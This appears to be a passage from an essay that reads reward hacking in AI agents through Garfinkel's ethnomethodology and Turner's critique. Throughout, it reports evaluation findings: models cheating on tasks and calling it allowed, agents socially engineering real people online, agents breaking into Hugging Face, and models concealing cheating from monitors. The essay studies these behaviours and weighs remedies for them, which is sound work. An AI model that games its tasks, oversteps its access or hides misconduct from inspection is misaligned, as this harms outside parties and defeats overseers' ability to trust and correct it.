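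AISI did find some evidence for the claim. When it asked models about their cheating afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. They often described it as allowed, which AISI thinks may reflect genuine misunderstanding. By contrast, OpenAI's o3 had readily conceded to METR that its cheating went against the user's intention. The rules may be less obvious in a hacking exercise, where the task itself is to break into something.

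An incident in July 2026 shows how unclear background expectancies can be. AISI had given agents access to the open internet for a cybersecurity test, and its *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that some of them took sustained action against real people and organisations. Nobody had told the agents what they must not do online. The technical report, quoted in *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), gives the example of social engineering, which means tricking people into granting access. It notes that this is a recognised part of hacking and that clearer instructions might have helped. An agent could therefore know how hackers work and still do something AISI did not want. Garfinkel's ticktacktoe players shared a familiar game before the student spoiled it, but hardly anyone has run hacking exercises for software agents on the open internet,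 so there may not yet be settled expectancies for an agent to lack.

The accountability claim has two parts. The first is whether anyone holds a system to expectations, which we can easily establish beforehand by asking who will see what the system does, whether they can object, and whether the objection will change anything. The second is whether the system "holds itself" to an expectation. This is much harder to establish, because the usual evidence that it doesn't is that it games. Without a separate measure, this part of the claim is circular in the way the critics say.

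The half of the account about other people's objections also makes predictions. The best evidence for it is still that GPT-5 cheated much less when Zhong and colleagues let it exit the task and ask for human help. An engineer can reply that this merely added an option, and that explaining why the model used it doesn't require the idea of accountability. To distinguish the two views, researchers could penalize one model for an exploit and give another the same penalty along with the reason for it. If people's objections work as Garfinkel describes, the second model should also avoid exploits that look different but are wrong for the same reason. If only the size of the penalty matters, the two models should behave alike.

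### What Garfinkel wanted from ELIZA

Many ethnomethodologists would refuse to take these tests, because they commonly leave it to others to explain what causes people to act as they do. At a meeting in 1964, the sociologist Erving Goffman argued that witches obviously aren't real and that sociologists should use arguments to correct people who believe in them. Garfinkel and his colleague Harvey Sacks answered that a sociologist's first job is to describe the practices by which people make witches real and consequential for one another.

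Garfinkel took the same approach to computers. In the mid-1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that conducted typed conversations. ELIZA searched each message for keywords and replied according to a script. The best-known script imitated a psychotherapist, so if a user mentioned their mother, ELIZA might reply with a question about their family. When it found no keyword, it could print "Please go on". Some users became convinced that ELIZA understood them, which Weizenbaum regarded as a delusion.

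Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA at Harvard in 1967 and 1968, thought that Weizenbaum was wrong to look in the program for an explanation of how its exchanges with users made sense. Anyone could read the script and say exactly how the program turned one text into another, but the program supplied only half of the exchange. Garfinkel compared it to a duet that one can't understand until the other violinist plays. Users treated each reply as an answer to what they had just typed, and they waited for later replies to make earlier ones clear. He had seen people do this without a computer in an earlier experiment, where students asked a supposed counsellor about their personal problems and found advice in the answers, which were "yes" or "no" in random order.

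In 1969, at the University of California, Los Angeles, Garfinkel and his student William Korn tried to make a similar program called LYRIC fail. Garfinkel typed hesitations such as "Uh" and "I'm thinking about what to tell" until the terminal printed "MACHINE DOWN". Korn typed the lyrics of a Beatles song. Only fifteen runs survive, and Garfinkel never turned them into a finished study, so they show what interested him but establish little. He was using disruption to reveal what users ordinarily contribute, as he had with ticktacktoe.

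With reward hacking, as with ELIZA, knowing how the program works doesn't explain how people interpret it. Even when the score and the training method are fully known, they explain only what the program does, and not why onlookers see a boat failing to race rather than a new kind of game. Garfinkel's work on ELIZA addresses how people interpret the program, so by his own standards the account doesn't fail by leaving the boat's circling unexplained. But anyone who uses it to explain why systems game, as in the missing-background and accountability claims, is asking more of it than Garfinkel did, and can't defend it by saying that he never tried to explain the program's behaviour.

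### Turner's objection

Such a person also has to answer Stephen Turner, a philosopher of social science. In *The Social Theory of Practices*, Turner (1994) argues that the tacit understandings theorists attribute to whole groups are poor causes. If a practice is something hidden that the members of a group share, it must pass from one person to another, and Turner finds no plausible mechanism for this, because a learner can see and hear only what other people do. Two onlookers might both complain about the circling boat, one because she sails and knows the rules, the other because the circling bores him. Their agreement doesn't show that they hold the same presupposition. In *Two Concepts of Practices*, the philosopher Joseph Rouse, who admits to talking about practices a good deal himself, reports Turner's verdict that appeals to shared practices are "pseudoexplanatory".

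Turner (2001), in *Throwing out the Tacit Rule Book*, is also suspicious of arguments that some things could not happen unless people shared practices. Garfinkel's claim that trust is a condition of stable joint activity looks like one of these. Turner proposes instead that each person has acquired habits, which may differ between people and still fit together well enough. *Prolegomena to a Polanyian Theory of Practice* (1998), a review of his earlier book, objects that this is needlessly atomistic because it relies on individual habits for the whole explanation. Garfinkel's constitutive expectancies give the objection some support, since they include what players expect one another to expect, which is hard to describe as a habit that each player just happened to have.

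The criticism applies less clearly to Garfinkel than it first appears to, because he also rejected the idea that people understand each other through an overlapping stock of beliefs. It applies more clearly to the claim that gaming comes from a missing background, since that claim seems to treat the background as an object that people have and the boat's program lacked.

However, we can restate the claim without a shared object by saying only that training a model on certain texts or examples changes how it behaves. Turner is right that we can't trace what each person learned from whom, but developers know what text they used to train a language model, and they could in principle train a second model without some of it and compare the two. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the newcomer picked up some of the group's norms but also copied habits that the group did not share.

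Turner's argument also leaves room for an account of what makes an act a violation. In football, the offside rule explains why the referee disallowed a goal, even though it doesn't explain why the striker ran forward too early. An account of this kind can also be wrong, which distinguishes it from a change of vocabulary. For example, CAISI once told models taking CVE-Bench, a test in which they exploit known security flaws, not to look up any further information about the flaw on the internet. It later decided that this ban was too broad, because human researchers often download a program's source code to inspect it. It rewrote the rules to allow models to download source code but not to look up ready-made exploits. The new instructions also reduced false alarms from the models that reviewed the transcripts. CAISI had learned something about what counts as cheating in this kind of work, but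 nothing about what causes a model to cheat.

### What should a designer change?

The accounts also differ in the remedies they suggest, and some of these have much better evidence behind them than others:

| Remedy | Accounts that suggest it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Longer or clearer instructions | Missing background, incomplete contracts | Almost ended gaming in some tasks and barely reduced it in others |
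| Better proxies | Mathematics of misspecified rewards | More human judgements allow more optimisation before quality falls, though the benefit grows slowly |
| Learning norms from sanctions | Appropriateness framework (described below) | Partial success in one experiment, where the learner also copied irrelevant habits |
| A way to object to a task | Accountability | A large fall in cheating for two OpenAI models and a much smaller one for Claude Opus 4.1 |
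| Monitoring with penalties | Accountability, incomplete contracts | A large fall during training, according to the monitor that set the penalties |

Better proxies have the most systematic support, and they can be derived from the formal theory without Garfinkel. Inoculation prompting looks closer to his idea because it changes what the exploit counts as, but a simpler explanation fits most of the results.

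Clearer instructions are easy to write, and CAISI recommends stating all the rules an evaluator means to enforce and no others. Overly strict rules prevent honest solutions and so lead evaluators to underestimate what a model can do. CAISI therefore adapts its remedies to the task. It now runs its coding tests entirely offline, but in its cybersecurity tests models may still install software and visit approved sites.

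#### Learning from disapproval

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), most of them at Google DeepMind, developed the position closest to an ethnomethodology of AI behaviour in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, although they did not set out to explain reward hacking. They reject the idea that a society works because its members share an underlying goal. They argue that people disagree deeply and live together with the help of norms and institutions that settle conflicts. They conclude that an AI system should learn what is appropriate in each setting, since a comedy-writing assistant and a kindergarten teacher's assistant need different standards.

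In their theory, a norm exists where people across a society conventionally approve or disapprove of some behaviour. They call such expressions of approval and disapproval sanctions. Some norms are explicit, like laws. Others are implicit, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, and nobody can put these into words that everyone would accept. Suppose m is what an actor remembers, and m′ is the same memory with a record of disapproval added after somebody did a. The actor is sensitive to the sanction if

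p(a | m′) < p(a | m),

which means that the added record makes it less likely to do a itself. The actor need not have been the target. A person can learn from gossip that a colleague's joke went down badly, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning a system learns from its own rewards.

This framework supplies the causal mechanism that ethnomethodology leaves out, and it provides part of what Turner asks for. Norms pass between people through disapproval that others can see or hear about, and people need only classify actions in compatible ways, even if their internal states differ. But the framework loses Garfinkel's distinction between preference rules and basic rules. The hard shot in mixed doubles and the moved mark in ticktacktoe both meet with disapproval, so both count as the same kind of norm violation.

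Leibo and colleagues conjecture that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms if they understand which actions are sanctions. Even people can fail to understand this, as in the story Leibo and colleagues retell of an anthropologist living with an Inuit community in northern Canada. She missed repeated warnings against showing emotion in public until her hosts resorted to stronger ones. When Wynn and colleagues' newcomer had only its memory to go on, it may have failed because it, too, did not recognise a bare refusal as disapproval.

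In their framework, Leibo and colleagues assume that systems trained on human writing will escape the indifference to side effects that people had feared from reinforcement learning. This assumption has held up poorly. They consider an old worry that a cleaning robot would throw away a stray phone along with the sweet wrappers, and reply that a language model already knows the difference and can simply be told to behave as a human janitor would. They were right that models have this knowledge, but developers have since applied a great deal of reinforcement learning to such systems, and models that know what users want often game their tasks anyway.

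For future systems, they suggest automatically detecting disapproval in what users write and using it as a reward. They recognise that users can abuse this, as some did in 2016 when they taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages, so they propose checking new norms before putting them into effect. A harder problem is that disapproval becomes another proxy once a system is trained to avoid it, because the system gets the same reward for behaving well as for making its misbehaviour harder to notice.

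#### A right of appeal

A remedy closer to the accountability claim is to let a system challenge the task. In a 2026 blog post, the AI researcher Beren discusses agents at OpenAI that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. By his account, the agents apparently had an impossible task, because files they needed were missing, and they had no way to tell anyone. He points out that attacking outsiders was known to be wrong. Any language model asked to judge the attack would have classified it as wrong, but nobody had connected that knowledge to the program that awarded the reward.

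He proposes a right of appeal. An agent that believes a task is impossible would submit evidence that is easy to check, such as proof that a file is missing, and state how likely it thinks the appeal is to succeed. A chain of increasingly careful judges, with a human at the end, would decide. To discourage frivolous appeals, training would penalise the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). If an appeal really has a 30 percent chance, the average penalty is 0.57 for claiming 90 percent (0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.81) and 0.21 for claiming 30 percent, so the agent does best by giving its honest estimate. To catch agents that keep quiet about broken tasks, he would also make them assess an appeal at random moments.

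Beren calls the proposal speculative. The exit in Zhong and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing it, but that exit only ended the run, whereas an appeal would also lead somebody to repair the task. An appeal resembles Garfinkel's subjects demanding an explanation. Its main weakness is that an agent might learn to produce evidence that convinces the judge of a defect that isn't there.

#### Inspection and its limits

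Institutions that inspect and penalise face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Where models often break the rules, CAISI recommends that evaluators add a language model that checks for violations and automatically fails those attempts. AISI also reviews transcripts by hand, since models often cheat without mentioning it in their written reasoning and don't reliably admit it when asked. AISI warns that pressure to evaluate new models quickly could make this slow work hard to do properly.

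Inspection can also teach models to hide misconduct rather than stop it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misconduct was so easy to see, and it credits OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, a choice that reduces the pressure to conceal intentions. METR says it might worry more if future models showed much less misconduct, because they might only have learned to evade detection. An outside evaluator can't tell whether that has happened without deep access to the developer's internal systems. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal team to approve its post. It reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but it tells readers not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.
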